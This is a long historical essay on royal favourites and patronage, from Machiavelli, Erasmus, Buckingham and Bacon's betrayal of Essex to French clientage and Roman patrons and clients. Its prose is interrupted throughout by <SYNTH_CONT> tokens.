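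Machiavelli's example of what to avoid is the emperor Maximilian. One of Maximilian's own agents said that he consulted nobody and yet never got his own way. He kept his plans secret until he began to carry them out, and when the people around him then objected, he gave in. As a result, nobody could rely on anything he had decided.

Machiavelli does not expect these advisers to love the prince. He says each will think of his own interests, and that men always turn out bad unless something forces them to be good. The prince therefore does not need to find out who his real friends are, only to compare what several self-interested people tell him. But he has to know what to ask. A courtier who sees that the prince's brother is robbing the treasury may not mention it if the prince asks only about the harvest. Ottaviano's prince also has a chosen council, but its members may speak to him about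 anything, and a second council, made up of commoners, advises the first.

The two books disagree most about whether advice can improve a ruler. Ottaviano thinks a good courtier can make a reasonably promising prince virtuous. Machiavelli says that good advice comes from the prince's wisdom, so a prince who isn't wise will never be well advised, unless he happens to hand everything over to one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. There is a lot of truth in this, since someone has to choose the advisers and decide between them, but it leaves a foolish prince's subjects with no remedy.

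Erasmus wanted to guard a prince against flatterers before he was old enough to choose his friends. He had translated Plutarch's essay on flatterers into Latin and dedicated it to Henry VIII of England. In *The Education of a Christian Prince*, written in 1516 for the future Charles V, he warns that the boy's nurses, playmates, tutors, doctors and preachers will all flatter him. Even the confessor, who could advise him most frankly, usually looks after his own interests. The most dangerous flatterers, as Plutarch had shown, are those who pretend to be candid.

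Erasmus's most drastic proposal is to punish people who corrupt a young prince, with death if the case is bad enough. He argues that the law hangs a thief for a few coins, and a flatterer does far more damage. If people find the idea too new, he suggests, the authorities could announce that someone already convicted of another capital crime is being executed for flattery. The announcement would be a lie, although its purpose is to teach the prince to love the truth. Such a law would also be very dangerous to honest men, since courtiers could use it to get rid of any rival who had paid the prince a compliment.

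His gentler suggestions are better. If people call the prince "Unconquerable", he should ask himself whether his temper has conquered him. Painters should show him at work, like the Alexander who covered one ear while hearing a case. Above all he should read, because a dead author, who wants nothing from him and has no position to lose, can tell him things that his friends would not dare to. But Charles could not learn from an ancient author that his own ministers were cheating him.

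Thomas More, whom Erasmus knew, might have been both an honest adviser and a king's friend. In the 1519 letter published as *Erasmus to Ulrich von Hutten*, Erasmus described him as "born and made for friendship". More had avoided courts because he hated tyranny and loved equality, and Henry VIII had great trouble persuading him to come to his, though Erasmus thought no prince could be more courteous or less demanding than Henry. In 1535 Henry had More beheaded for refusing to accept him as head of the Church.

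### Why a king's friend was everybody's business

More lost his life because the king's affection ended, but many people in England were more afraid of royal affection that lasted. Laurie Shannon explains why in *Sovereign Amity* (2002), a study of friendship in Shakespeare's time. Writers of the period took from Cicero the idea that a friend is another self, and they defined friendship by likeness and equality. This ideal appealed to private men because it described a bond that nobody had commanded. A king, however, had no equal in his kingdom. If he took such a friend, he either lowered himself to a subject's level or raised a subject to share his power, and he let a private preference govern what belonged to everyone. A good king was therefore supposed to give up private friends, as Prince Hal gives up Falstaff in Shakespeare's *Henry IV*.

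Shannon's argument explains why people could object to a favourite even if he was able and sincerely loved the king. Bacon thought that a king who wanted company had to accept the drawbacks of raising a friend almost to equality, but the king's subjects had reason to think that those drawbacks fell on them.

### Buckingham

Bacon dedicated the 1625 *Essays* to George Villiers, Duke of Buckingham, the greatest royal favourite of his day. He predicted that Buckingham's name would be like a precious ointment to posterity, and told him he had "planted things that are like to last". A former soldier murdered Buckingham three years later, and crowds celebrated his death.

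Villiers was a younger son of a Leicestershire knight. He had little money, but he was very handsome and danced well. James I first noticed him in 1614, when Villiers was 21. Enemies of the Earl of Somerset, then the king's favourite, saw their chance and helped Villiers to a place at court. The queen and the Archbishop of Canterbury also supported him. He became a gentleman of the king's bedchamber in 1615, an earl in 1617, Lord Admiral in 1619 and a duke in 1623.

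James told his council that he loved Buckingham more than anyone else, and that Christ had his John and he had his George. Historians still argue whether the two men were lovers, but their letters leave little doubt of their affection. James's affection gave Buckingham control of much of the royal patronage. People who wanted an office or a title had to approach him, and he found money, titles and rich marriages for his relations.

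It also left Buckingham with nothing to fall back on if James tired of him, as James had tired of Somerset. Buckingham protected himself by befriending the heir, Prince Charles. In 1623 the two young men rode to Madrid in disguise to win Charles a Spanish bride, while James worried about them at home. When the marriage plan failed, they came back and pushed for war with Spain, which James had spent his reign trying to avoid. La Boétie had warned favourites that even if they survived one ruler, they would not be safe from the next. Buckingham was an exception, because Charles trusted him more than ever when James died in 1625.

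The war went badly. An expedition against Cadiz in 1625 achieved nothing, and many of its men came home sick and hungry. In 1626 the House of Commons impeached Buckingham, and one of its leaders, Sir John Eliot, compared him to Sejanus. Charles said that Eliot must mean him to be Tiberius. He dissolved Parliament to save his friend, and so lost the taxes it had been ready to vote.

Charles then demanded a forced loan from his richer subjects and imprisoned dozens of gentlemen who refused to pay. In 1627 Buckingham led an army to the Île de Ré, off the French coast, to help the Protestants of La Rochelle. He showed courage, but the siege failed, and fewer than half of his soldiers came home. Householders in the south of England had to lodge and feed unpaid troops. In 1628 Parliament made Charles accept the Petition of Right, which condemned forced loans, imprisonment without stated cause and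 the billeting of soldiers. The Commons also named Buckingham as the chief cause of the country's troubles.

That August, John Felton stabbed Buckingham to death in Portsmouth. Felton was a lieutenant who had served at Ré. The government owed him pay, Buckingham had passed him over for promotion, and he had read the Commons' complaint. People drank Felton's health in the streets. They blamed the favourite much more than the king who had given him his power, as La Boétie said people always do.

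Charles did have a friend by Cicero's test of a tyrant. He stood by Buckingham even when doing so harmed him, was distraught at his murder, and afterwards brought up Buckingham's sons with his own children. There is no good reason to think that Buckingham's attachment to him was false. But neither man seems to have given the other the candid criticism that Bacon thought the best remedy for self-flattery, and other people suffered for their mistakes, including the soldiers and sailors, many of whom were still waiting for their wages after Buckingham's death.

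## What did great nobles and their followers owe each other?

Great nobles and ministers owed their followers protection and help with their careers, and the followers owed them service, information, company and sometimes armed support. Historians call this early modern form of patronage "clientage". People in France and England spoke of it as friendship, or even as devotion until death. But courts could not hold most followers to such promises, and many changed masters. Francis Bacon, who thought that friendship survived mainly between superiors and inferiors, accepted land from the Earl of Essex and later helped convict him of treason.

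### What followers gave and received

The French Academy's dictionary of 1694 defines a patron as a prince, minister or great lord to whom people attach themselves to make their fortune. His closest followers lived in or around his household and were called *domestiques*. Mousnier explains in *Les fidélités et les clientèles en France aux XVIe, XVIIe et XVIIIe siècles* (1982) that these were relations, squires and secretaries, not cooks and grooms. They carried out missions and managed business for their lord, and expected him to support them and find them offices. Parents placed their children with men who could make their careers, and a follower often married into his master's family.

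Besides copying letters, a secretary might manage his patron's money or become his friend. Kettering (1999) notes in *Household Service and Literary Patronage* that Paul Pellisson managed the money of Nicolas Fouquet, Louis XIV's finance minister. The scholar Peiresc was secretary to Guillaume Du Vair, a leading judge, and also his companion and friend. Neither man had married, and in Kettering's view Peiresc became a kind of substitute family for Du Vair.

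Other followers lived on their own estates and came when their lord needed them. In 1628 the Duke of La Rochefoucauld arrived at the siege of La Rochelle with 1,500 nobles from Poitou. But Roger Mettam points out in his *Conclusion* to a volume of essays on patronage that a client could go home from a war once he thought he had done his duty.

### The language of letters

In French letters, the ranks of the writer and the reader governed the wording. Nicolas Catinat, a soldier from a newly ennobled family, received many letters of congratulation when he became a marshal in 1693. He had to work out how his new rank affected his replies, as Sternberg describes in *Epistolary Ceremonial*. A warm phrase in such a letter may therefore reflect the two men's positions more than their feelings.

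The word *ami* ("friend") had the same ambiguity as *amicus*. According to Mettam, people of rank at some courts used it as a courtesy to somebody slightly lower. Historians also use it when they can't tell who was the patron. Cardinal Mazarin obtained favours at the French court for the bishop of Carpentras, who obtained favours from the Pope for Mazarin, and one modern historian calls them friends.

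Followers described themselves in much stronger terms. They said they had "given" themselves to a master, or that they were his "creatures", meaning that he had made them what they were. Several of Louis XIII's ministers called themselves creatures of Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister, and Richelieu called himself the King's creature. In England, Robert Cecil, Elizabeth I's Secretary, told Bacon that he was the Queen's creature and could not risk losing her.

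### Mousnier's devoted followers

Mousnier thought many of these people meant what they said. He distinguished ordinary clients, who exchanged services for rewards and could decently change patrons, from *fidèles*, or faithful followers. A *fidèle* gave himself to his master completely, took on all his interests and wishes, and was ready to die for him. The master owed him affection, protection and complete trust. They made this bond by declaring it to each other, and set no limit to what either might have to do.

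Mousnier's best example is Bassompierre, a gentleman from Lorraine who planned to visit the kings of France and Spain before deciding which to serve. In March 1599, however, he told Henri IV of France that he was too charmed to look for another master and would serve him until death. Henri embraced him and promised him affection and advancement. Bassompierre recorded the date in his memoirs and said he had counted himself a Frenchman ever since. He seems to have been sincere, although he also gained a generous employer.

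Some of Mousnier's other examples are weaker. In 1623 Robert Arnauld d'Andilly defended the finance minister Schomberg against a charge of embezzlement. He said he belonged to the King, not to Schomberg, so he would have left if Schomberg had been guilty. Mousnier concludes that a man who did belong to Schomberg would have stayed and helped him steal. But Arnauld doesn't say this, and he may only have wanted to sound like an independent witness.

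Mousnier also shows how often followers left. In 1627 Richelieu tried to recruit Pontis, a lieutenant in the royal guards, because he wanted officers who belonged to him "without exception and without reserve". Pontis refused, saying that Richelieu himself would blame him for deserting the King so soon after the King had promoted him. But Pontis recalls that in 1642 Louis XIII asked him why nearly all the men he had made captains had left him, one of them for Richelieu.

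Mousnier admits there were a fair number of such desertions, but argues that public opinion condemned them. Montrésor, who left the service of the King's brother, the Duke of Orléans, wrote at length to justify himself. He had followed the duke into disgrace and exile, but the duke repeatedly abandoned him and left him out of a treaty with the King in 1637. Montrésor would hardly have written such a long defense if nobody had expected him to be loyal. So Mousnier is probably right that French nobles admired this kind of devotion, but his evidence comes largely from memoirs, whose writers had good reason to make themselves look faithful.

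### Kettering's clients and brokers

Sharon Kettering rejected Mousnier's picture as too idealistic. In her essays, which Carroll (2003) reviews, she describes clientage as a voluntary tie between people of unequal status, in which the patron provides material benefits in return for the client's loyalty. She accepts that they might also be fond of each other, but she thinks the exchange held them together, so a patron with nothing left to give could expect his clients to look for another.

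Kettering's *Patronage in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century France* (2002) distinguishes clientage from friendship by its obligatory exchange. Friends did each other favours too, but a client who got nothing for his service had a grievance even if his patron liked him. People used the same words for friends, clients and relations, so Kettering had to tell these relationships apart by the parties' ranks and what they did for each other.

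This is a sensible test, but it can be hard to apply. The historian Arlette Jouanna also drew a clear line between friendship and clientage. Mettam objects that clients judged how much they owed and whether to continue the relationship, which she says only friends did. He also describes a much looser system than Mousnier's. A family that wanted posts in both the army and the Church might court the provincial governor and the archbishop at the same time. Clients could demand a lot in return for their support, and in the sixteenth century the dukes of Guise gave a great deal to win over middling nobles in their own provinces.

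Kettering relies largely on letters, especially those between ministers in Paris and the nobles, judges and officials of Provence. Historians of clientage also use household accounts and muster rolls. These sources are better than memoirs for learning who got which office and who recommended him. But people wrote to ministers mostly when they wanted something, so the letters probably make clientage look more like a series of bargains than it was.

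Brokers, who passed on favours that belonged to somebody else, were also important. A minister in Paris might need the support of judges in Provence whom he had never met. A local nobleman knew which of them wanted a pension or a post for a son. The minister let the nobleman recommend people for these rewards, and in return the judges were grateful to the nobleman and cooperated with the minister. Kettering argues in *Patrons, Brokers, and Clients in Seventeenth-Century France* (1986) that the crown gained control of the country by changing how it delegated its patronage in the provinces. Ministers increasingly distributed royal favours through their own brokers instead of leaving this to great nobles, who had used the favours to build their own followings.

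A client at the end of such a chain might never meet his patron. Carroll wonders how many of his clients Richelieu would have recognised, and whether he could have named their wives and children. He contrasts these clients with the 1,500 nobles who, the duke of La Rochefoucauld told the King, were all his relatives. Carroll also thinks that many of the Prince of Condé's followers in the sixteenth century were friends, kinsmen and allies who treated him as first among equals. If so, Kettering's definition of a client doesn't fit them.

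Her account still explains the desertions better than Mousnier's. A follower with a family to provide for could not easily stay with a ruined master, however much he loved him. Carroll's own study of feuds, *Vengeance, Kinship Solidarity and Affinity in Late-Medieval and Early Modern France*, likewise finds the ties between patrons and clients particularly unreliable. Lords who wanted someone beaten up often hired soldiers rather than relying on their clients.

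### Bacon on followers

Bacon first published "Of Followers and Friends" in 1597, when he had been a follower of Essex for several years. It is mostly practical advice for great men. Bacon warns them against followers who are too expensive or constantly ask for favours, and against those who join them only out of anger at someone else. He says an ordinary follower should expect no more than "countenance, recommendation, and protection from wrongs". He thinks the best reason to follow a great man is that he promotes merit in everybody. He also thinks soldiers may properly follow a commander, so long as the commander avoids too much display and popularity.

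Bacon ends the essay by remarking that friendship survives mainly between superior and inferior, because their fortunes are joined. This reverses the old view that friendship needs equality, though Cicero had already supplied half of the argument. His Laelius blamed competition for office for ending friendships, but concluded that friends should care less about office, while Bacon looked for friendship between people who would not have to compete.

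Inequality prevents envy only if the gap stays wide. A secretary who becomes a minister may compete with his old master. The two fortunes are also less closely joined than Bacon suggests, because a follower can find another patron and a patron can easily replace a follower. Equals can share their fortunes too, as merchants do when they own a ship together. Bacon gives a good reason why unequal friends might quarrel less, but it no longer holds when one can save himself by leaving the other.

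### Land with a reservation

In the 1590s Francis Bacon, a clever lawyer with little money, served as an adviser to the Earl of Essex, Elizabeth's favourite. In his account of their friendship, the *Apology* (1604, reprinted in James Spedding's *Letters and Life of Francis Bacon*), Bacon says he chose Essex because he thought him the man best able to do the country good, not because he hoped to rise through him. Bacon neglected his own career to write papers for the earl, and brought in his brother Anthony, an expert on foreign affairs.

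In return, Essex tried hard to have Bacon made Solicitor General. When the Queen gave the post to someone else in 1595, Essex visited Bacon at Twickenham. "You fare ill because you have chosen me for your mean and dependance," he said, and insisted on giving him some land. Bacon replied that people used to call the Duke of Guise the greatest usurer in France, because he had given away his whole estate and left other men obliged to him. He advised Essex not to do the same, because Essex would find many bad debtors.

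When Essex pressed him to take the land, Bacon accepted, but compared himself to a tenant doing homage, who by law always reserved his faith to the king and to his other lords. "I can be no more yours than I was," Bacon said, "and it must be with the ancient savings." He sold the land for £1,800 and thought it was worth more.

Bacon's comparison fits Mousnier's distinction between feudal tenants, whose obligations were fixed by law and custom, and devoted followers (*fidèles*), who promised everything. Bacon was accepting a large personal gift but taking on only a tenant's limited obligations. However, he is the only witness to this conversation, and he published his account after he had prosecuted Essex, when it was extremely useful to him. Even if the account is accurate, Essex may have taken the remark as a lawyer's joke.

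Bacon also gave his patron, Essex, unwelcome advice. He wanted Essex to win the Queen over by patient attention, but Essex thought she gave way only to pressure. Bacon told him not to build up a following among soldiers or the common people, because this would make her jealous, and compared both kinds of support to the wax wings of Icarus. He said Essex had begun to resemble a doctor who keeps his patients ill so that they will still need him. Essex took this well, Bacon says, but seldom asked his opinion for about eighteen months before going to Ireland in 1599.

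### From York House to the scaffold

Essex went to Ireland to put down a rebellion, but he made a truce with its leader and came home without the Queen's permission, and she confined him. In June 1600 she had her councillors hear the charges against him at York House in London. Bacon, who did legal work for her, wrote that he would count it one of her greatest favours if she spared him from taking part, but added that no duty to a subject could weaken his duty to her. She wanted him there, and he spoke about a history book dedicated to Essex that she thought seditious. He had earlier tried to joke her out of her anger at its author by saying that the man had committed theft rather than treason, because he had stolen so much from Tacitus.

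Afterwards Bacon tried to get Essex back to court. With the earl's agreement, he wrote two letters to show the Queen how loyal Essex was, one supposedly from Bacon's brother Anthony to Essex and the other supposedly Essex's reply. This deception for his patron's sake fits badly with the order of duties Bacon claimed to observe. The plan failed, and for three months the Queen would not look at Bacon. He told her that many people disliked him because they thought he had been against Essex, and that she disliked him because she knew he had been for Essex. He then decided to stop interceding.

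On 8 February 1601 Essex led armed followers into London, hoping that the citizens would join him. They didn't, and he stood trial eleven days later. Bacon spoke for the prosecution. When Essex claimed that he had only been protecting himself from his enemies, Bacon compared him to the Duke of Guise, who had gone into the streets of Paris in 1588 with a few gentlemen and raised the city against the king. Essex called on "Mr Bacon against Mr Bacon" and told the court about the invented letters. The Queen had Essex beheaded on 25 February. Bacon then drafted the official account of his treasons, and later received £1,200 from one rebel's fine.

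Essex's other friends also had to save themselves. Lord Mountjoy, who commanded in Ireland, had taken part in some of the earl's secret plans. His secretary, Fynes Moryson, recorded that Mountjoy had previously insisted on his dignity with Cecil, but when news of the arrest arrived he "fell flat to the ground" and made himself entirely Cecil's dependant. He avoided two of his closest friends because they were known followers of Essex, took his most secret papers back from Moryson, and was ready to escape to France. The Queen needed him and chose not to know what he had done. Bacon later addressed his *Apology* to Mountjoy as a friend of Essex who could judge him fairly, but Mountjoy, though he knew the facts, could hardly condemn anyone for leaving the earl.

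### Who broke faith?

Essex certainly broke faith with the Queen, but it is harder to say that he did so with Bacon. He had promised to help Bacon and did so generously, listened to his criticism, and admitted that his own support had harmed Bacon's chances. He was free to ignore Bacon's advice. He betrayed a confidence by telling the court about the letters, but he was on trial for his life and Bacon was accusing him. He treated the men who followed him into London much worse, because several of them died for following him.

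Bacon defends himself by ranking his duties. An honest man, he says, will forsake his king rather than God, and his friend rather than his king, but will give up any worldly advantage, and sometimes his life, rather than forsake his friend. On this view, Essex ended Bacon's obligation by taking up arms. Cicero would have agreed that Bacon must not help Essex, since Laelius condemned Blossius for being willing to follow Gracchus against the state. Spedding adds that Bacon had worked for Essex's return to favour right up to the rising, and asks why anyone should disbelieve a detailed story from a man not otherwise known as a liar.

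But even if the story is entirely true, it justifies only Bacon's refusal to join the rebellion and does not explain why he had to prosecute. He could have stayed loyal to the Queen without speaking against Essex, as Matius had stayed loyal to Caesar's memory without taking office under him. The Attorney General, Edward Coke, was already leading the prosecution. Bacon says that he never asked to take part and that the work was assigned to him along with the other lawyers. He had asked the Queen to excuse him before York House, but he does not say that he asked again in 1601, when Essex's life was at stake. Another request might have ended his career, but by his own ranking a career was one of the things a man should give up for his friend.

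Bacon's official account is harder still to excuse. In *Critical and Historical Essays*, Lord Macaulay says that even people who think a lawyer may "hang, draw, and quarter his benefactors" for a fee will hardly think it his duty to write abusive pamphlets about them after they are dead. Bacon's defence was that the Queen ordered him to write the account, and that her councillors told him what to say and then almost rewrote it. Macaulay answers that the government could have found someone else to write it.

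Bacon tried to help some of the survivors. He says the information he gave saved six of nine accused men from conviction. He also says Elizabeth noticed that he had written "my Lord of Essex" on almost every page of the official account. She had the first copies suppressed and the book reprinted with plain "Essex" or "the late Earl of Essex".

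## Did these friendships serve the weaker party?

These friendships did a great deal for a small number of dependants, most of whom already had some money or education. Many more people got a dinner, a little cash or the hope of help later. Most poor Romans probably had no patron who knew their names.

A dependant could gain money or goods, protection, and a better social position. He might also have some say in decisions or be free to leave the relationship. A man could do well in some of these respects and badly in others. *Clientelism from the Client's Perspective*, which compares many anthropologists' accounts of modern clients, likewise finds that different kinds of clientelism involve different trade-offs for the client.

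### What a good patron could do

The case that patrons helped their weaker friends is strongest for careers. Roman emperors filled posts without examinations or advertised vacancies, so they relied on people they trusted to tell them about candidates. Saller traces this patronage from the imperial court to the provinces, with a case study of North Africa, which produced many officials and eventually an emperor.

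Pliny's letters show how he helped his friend Suetonius, the future biographer of the emperors. He obtained a commission as military tribune for Suetonius, who didn't want it and asked him to pass it to a relative, which Pliny did. Later Pliny asked Trajan to give Suetonius, who had no children, the legal privileges of a father of three, and Trajan agreed. Suetonius gained a great deal from this friendship, which even let him act as a patron himself. But he was already an equestrian, and a tribune's commission would have been no use to a labourer.

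People of lower rank sometimes gained a lot too. The poet Ennius, who came to Rome from Calabria without Roman citizenship, got it through the son of Fulvius Nobilior, a general he had accompanied on campaign. But the earlier poet Naevius seems to have gone to prison for mocking the powerful Metellus family, and Konstan notes that nobody knows whether he had a patron's support.

Ennius described a great man who, after spending most of the day deliberating in the Forum and the Senate, sends for a humbler friend with whom he often shares his table, his conversation and his business. The friend is learned, loyal, content with his position and sparing with words, and ancient readers took him to be Ennius himself. The great man may well have valued his friend's opinion, but the friend had no vote in those deliberations and no way to insist on being heard.

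Pliny could also help friends recover money. His friend Atilius Crescens, who lived frugally on his savings, had lent some of them to a man who then died. The heir was a close friend of Pliny's correspondent Priscus, so Pliny asked Priscus to make sure that Crescens got back the loan and several years' interest. Barbara Levick writes in her sourcebook chapter *Patronage* that patronage "alleviated (a Marxist would say masked)" conflicts of interest between classes. Both words fit this case. Pliny's letter may have saved Crescens from poverty, but it didn't help creditors without an influential friend, and it gave them a reason to look for one instead of demanding better courts.

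### The patrons of Sicily

Patrons mainly promised protection, and events in Sicily between 73 and 71 BC show how well some of them kept that promise. The governor, Gaius Verres, plundered the island, and Cicero prosecuted him in 70. Cicero's speeches are one-sided, but they name many people. Brunt (1980), in *Patronage and Politics in the 'Verrines'*, used them to find out what the Sicilians' patrons at Rome had done.

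The Sicilians had many patrons. The Claudii Marcelli had protected the whole island, at least in name, since an ancestor captured Syracuse in the war against Hannibal. Pompey, the Scipios and other great families also had connections there. Yet the Senate extended Verres's term as governor twice, and nothing suggests that any of these patrons tried to stop it. Verres even replaced a festival in honour of the Marcelli with one in honour of himself, and the family did very little. Two men with Sicilian ties, Scipio and Sisenna, appeared for the defence at his trial.

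Patrons did save some individuals. When Verres threatened Diodorus of Malta with invented capital charges, Diodorus went to his patrons in Rome, and they got Verres to drop the matter. Sthenius of Thermae also fled to Rome. Verres convicted him in his absence, but the tribunes ruled that he could stay safely in the city. Both men kept their lives, but Verres could do what he liked with their property in Sicily, and Diodorus did not dare go home until a new governor arrived.

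Brunt thinks that many patrons neglected their provincial clients whenever a rich senator wanted something different. The senator might be a relation or a friend, so a patron could present his own interest as a moral duty. Communities took several patrons as insurance, but Brunt finds that this "did not give the Sicilians much cover". A patron was most likely to protect a client against people he didn't mind offending, which probably left clients with the least protection when they needed it most.

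### More people than patrons

The city of Rome had too many people for most of them to have an attentive patron. Augustus says that in 2 BC he gave money to slightly more than 200,000 people who were then receiving public grain. If the Senate's 600 or so members had divided these people equally, each senator would have had over 330. Giving each person one minute every morning would have taken a senator five and a half hours. Paying them all Martial's usual dole daily would have used up an income of 60,000 sesterces in 29 days.

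Senators were not the only patrons. If 5,000 rich equestrians had also taken part, each patron would have had about 36 people to look after, a much more manageable number. But the grain lists did not include slaves, foreigners or most women, and patrons had no reason to divide the poor equally, since they preferred people who could do something for them.

Andrew Wallace-Hadrill, who edited *Patronage in Ancient Society* (1989), argues that this shortage was a source of power. If people could reach a court, a loan or an office only through a patron, he could keep many of them obedient by helping a few and letting the rest hope. In a passage quoted in First Things, Wallace-Hadrill describes patronage as a network that passed the state's resources through personal relationships. On this view, the patrons' failure to relieve poverty did not weaken their control, because people who no longer needed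 help would have stopped calling on them.

The argument explains why callers put up with so much for so little. But it assumes that patrons controlled most people, which Brunt came to doubt. His long essay of 1988 attacked the historian Matthias Gelzer's 1912 argument that the most powerful Roman was the one whose clients and friends could bring out the most voters. *Publicity, Popularity and Patronage in the "Commentariolum Petitionis"* (Morstein-Marx 1998) tests Gelzer's argument against the *Handbook on Electioneering*. Quintus wants noblemen at his brother's side because they will make him look worthy of office, and never suggests that they could bring him masses of obedient clients. He expects lesser men, including influential freedmen and the heads of neighbourhood associations, to deliver votes. He also tells his brother to win over a large public with no personal tie to him.

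Morstein-Marx explains the nobles' success more simply, arguing that voters liked famous names. If he and Brunt are right, patrons controlled and helped fewer people than Gelzer thought. Wallace-Hadrill's argument can still hold for someone who urgently needed a loan or a speaker in court, but it is less convincing for a shopkeeper who wanted nothing from any senator.

### Hired scholars and tenant farmers

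Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, wrote the fullest attack on these friendships from the dependant's side. In *The Dependent Scholar*, better known as *On Salaried Posts in Great Houses*, he warns his friend Timocles against becoming a rich Roman's resident philosopher. He questions whether such a scholar is the rich man's friend or only his slave.

The scholar waits at the door before dawn, tips the servants and buys clothes he can't afford. Once the patron has chosen him, he enjoys one splendid dinner, while the older dependants mutter that he will be sitting at their end of the table within five days. The next morning the patron tells him to consider everything in the house his own, and says that a man of culture is surely above thinking about money. The patron then asks a friend to set the salary, and the friend chooses a tiny sum.

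In Lucian's satire *On Salaried Posts in Great Houses*, a patron hires a Greek scholar, but nobody in the house wants to learn anything. The patron wants a man with a long beard and a Greek cloak to walk beside his litter. A rich lady asks Thesmopolis, an elderly Stoic, to carry her pregnant lapdog on a journey, and the dog gives birth in his cloak. Another guest jokes that the Stoic has turned Cynic, a name that comes from the Greek word for dog. The steward pays the salary in small amounts, and the scholar spends it all on the tailor and the doctor. When the scholar is old and has gout, the patron dismisses him on an invented charge, and nobody else will employ him.

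By Lucian's account, the scholar gains almost nothing and loses his freedom. Lucian admits that he had never held such a post and relied on what others told him, and he obviously chose the funniest and worst stories. He also says that the scholars enter these houses out of love of luxury rather than need, which would make their misery partly their own fault. He later took a salaried job himself, in the Roman administration of Egypt. In his *Apology*, part of which is on Perseus, he imagines a friend laughing at the contradiction. His main defence is that serving the state is different from serving in a private house.

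This answer is better than it may sound, because an official's pay did not depend on how well he amused his employer at dinner. Lucian also sees that the scholar becomes more dependent over time. At the beginning he could easily have gone home. After twenty years he has lost his health, his other skills and his good name, so he can no longer leave, even though nobody is forcing him to stay.

Tenant farmers often had less choice at the start of the relationship. Woolf and Garnsey (1989) discuss these tenants, who were much poorer than the poets and senators, in *Patronage of the rural poor in the Roman world*. A tenant's landlord was often also his creditor, and if they fell out, the landlord was likely to know the magistrate. Pliny describes an estate he was thinking of buying, whose owner had repeatedly seized and sold the tenants' goods to cover unpaid rent. This reduced their debts for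 a while but left them without the means to farm, so they soon fell behind again.

Pliny was a kinder landlord. He reduced his tenants' rents substantially, but their arrears kept growing, and some of them gave up on paying and used up what they grew. He then proposed to take a share of the crop instead of money. This would help the tenants, since a bad harvest would reduce Pliny's income too. But he also planned to send his own men to watch the work and guard the crop. His tenants were much better off than those next door, mainly because they happened to have him as their landlord.

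### What gave the weaker party better terms

Anthropologists found similar ties in the twentieth century and could ask both sides about them. Julian Pitt-Rivers, who lived in a small Andalusian town around 1950, called patronage there "lopsided friendship". Eric Wolf developed the idea in a 1966 essay. He thought a useful friendship turned into patronage when one friend could supply far more than the other. The patron gives money and protection, and the client repays him in less measurable ways, such as with respect, information and political support. In Wolf's view, the client also has to prove his loyalty, for example by refusing to deal with the patron's rivals.

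James Scott, who studied South-East Asia, argued in the 1970s that a client got a better bargain if the patron badly needed his services, if he could get the same help elsewhere, or if he could manage without it. Where land was plentiful and workers scarce, lords had to treat their followers well or lose them. As the population grew and colonial police began to protect landlords' property, landlords needed loyal followers less, and many stopped lending grain or lowering rents after a bad harvest.

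A Roman case fits this theory. Around AD 390 Libanius, a teacher of rhetoric at Antioch in Syria, complained that peasants were paying army officers to protect them from landlords and tax collectors. Tenants whose families had worked his land for four generations had started telling him what work they would do. He took them to court, but a general supported them and they won. Libanius thought a landlord should be his tenants' only protector. His tenants evidently disagreed, although they now had to satisfy the general.

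In the Republic, the most important changes came through politics. Until 139 BC Romans announced their votes aloud, in groups. Alexander Yakobson, in *Secret ballot and its effects in the late Roman Republic*, accepts that a patron could watch and influence voters more easily in a small group than in a large crowd raising their hands, as at Athens. With a written ballot, a client could accept his patron's dinners and still vote for someone else. Laelius deplores this change in Cicero's dialogue on friendship. In *On the Laws* Cicero suggests letting the people keep their ballots as long as they show them to any respectable citizen who asks, which would have ended the secrecy. Marius, as tribune in 119 BC, had protected it by having the gangways to the voting place narrowed so that nobody could stand there and look at the ballots.

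A secret vote was also worth more because candidates had to earn it. Candidates for high office spent enormous sums on games, banquets and gifts to ordinary citizens. Yakobson argues that they would hardly have done this unless those citizens could affect the result, even in elections for consul, where the votes of the rich counted for far more. In 54 BC Cicero thought two candidates were certain to win because they had been so generous to the people. A third, Scaurus, handed out cash at his house, but the other two had given first. This was corrupt, but it let a poor man take money from several candidates. The emperors later moved elections to the Senate, and Juvenal says the people stopped caring about politics once they had no votes to sell.

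Public grain also helped, because citizens did not need a patron to get it. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus had the state sell them grain at a low fixed price, and in 58 BC Clodius made it free. Lucius Piso, a former consul, had fought Gracchus's law but queued for the grain with everyone else. According to Cicero, he told Gracchus that he would rather not see his property divided among the citizens, but that if it was, he would take his share. Piso was protesting against the law, but his example also shows how public grain differed from a patron's gift, since a citizen could collect it even after insulting the man who provided it.

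The usual grain ration, about 33 kilograms a month, fed one man with a little left over, so his family still had to earn most of its living. Duplá-Ansuategui (2025), in *Peter A. Brunt and the Social History of the Late Roman Republic*, reports that Brunt had little patience with historians who thought that free grain corrupted the poor. Brunt wondered whether they would object to a modern welfare state too, and pointed out that Rome had no unemployment benefit or charities for the poor. Competition for the people's favour had made the grain hard to take away. According to Suetonius, Augustus considered abolishing it but expected that somebody would bring it back to win popularity.

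In Athens in the fifth century BC, the rich general Cimon took down the fences around his fields so that anyone could take the fruit. He gave a plain dinner every day to the poor, or at least to those of his own district, and his companions swapped cloaks with badly dressed old men. His rival Pericles could not afford to match this, and Aristotle's school reports that he introduced public pay for jurors in response. Pay for other duties followed. Paul Millett argues in *Patronage in Ancient Society* that this pay, along with interest-free loans among friends, let Athenians do without private patrons.

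Placido and Fornis (2011), in *Evergetismo y relaciones clientelares en la sociedad ateniense del siglo IV a.C*, disagree. They think the pay was too small to live on and that many of the friendly loans concealed patronage. They also find rich men with useful crowds of friends throughout the fourth-century law-court speeches. They are surely right about the pay. A juror got three obols a day, half of what a building worker earned on the Acropolis, and only when the courts needed him. But even a poor man who still relied on patrons could benefit, because three obols he could count on made it easier to refuse a rich man's more humiliating offers. In one of the speeches they discuss, a poor man sues a rich one for hitting him and tells the jurors that the insult threatens them all, whereas a Roman in his position would usually have looked for a patron.

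### Horace on leaving

Horace also considers what a dependant can do without in *Epistles* 1.7, where he excuses his long absence to Maecenas. He describes a Calabrian host who presses pears on a guest and, when the guest politely declines, tells him that the pigs will get whatever he leaves. Horace says that Maecenas has not made him rich in this way, because a wise man gives what he values to people who deserve it. Horace therefore owes Maecenas real gratitude, but he is not obliged to spend the rest of his life at Maecenas's disposal.

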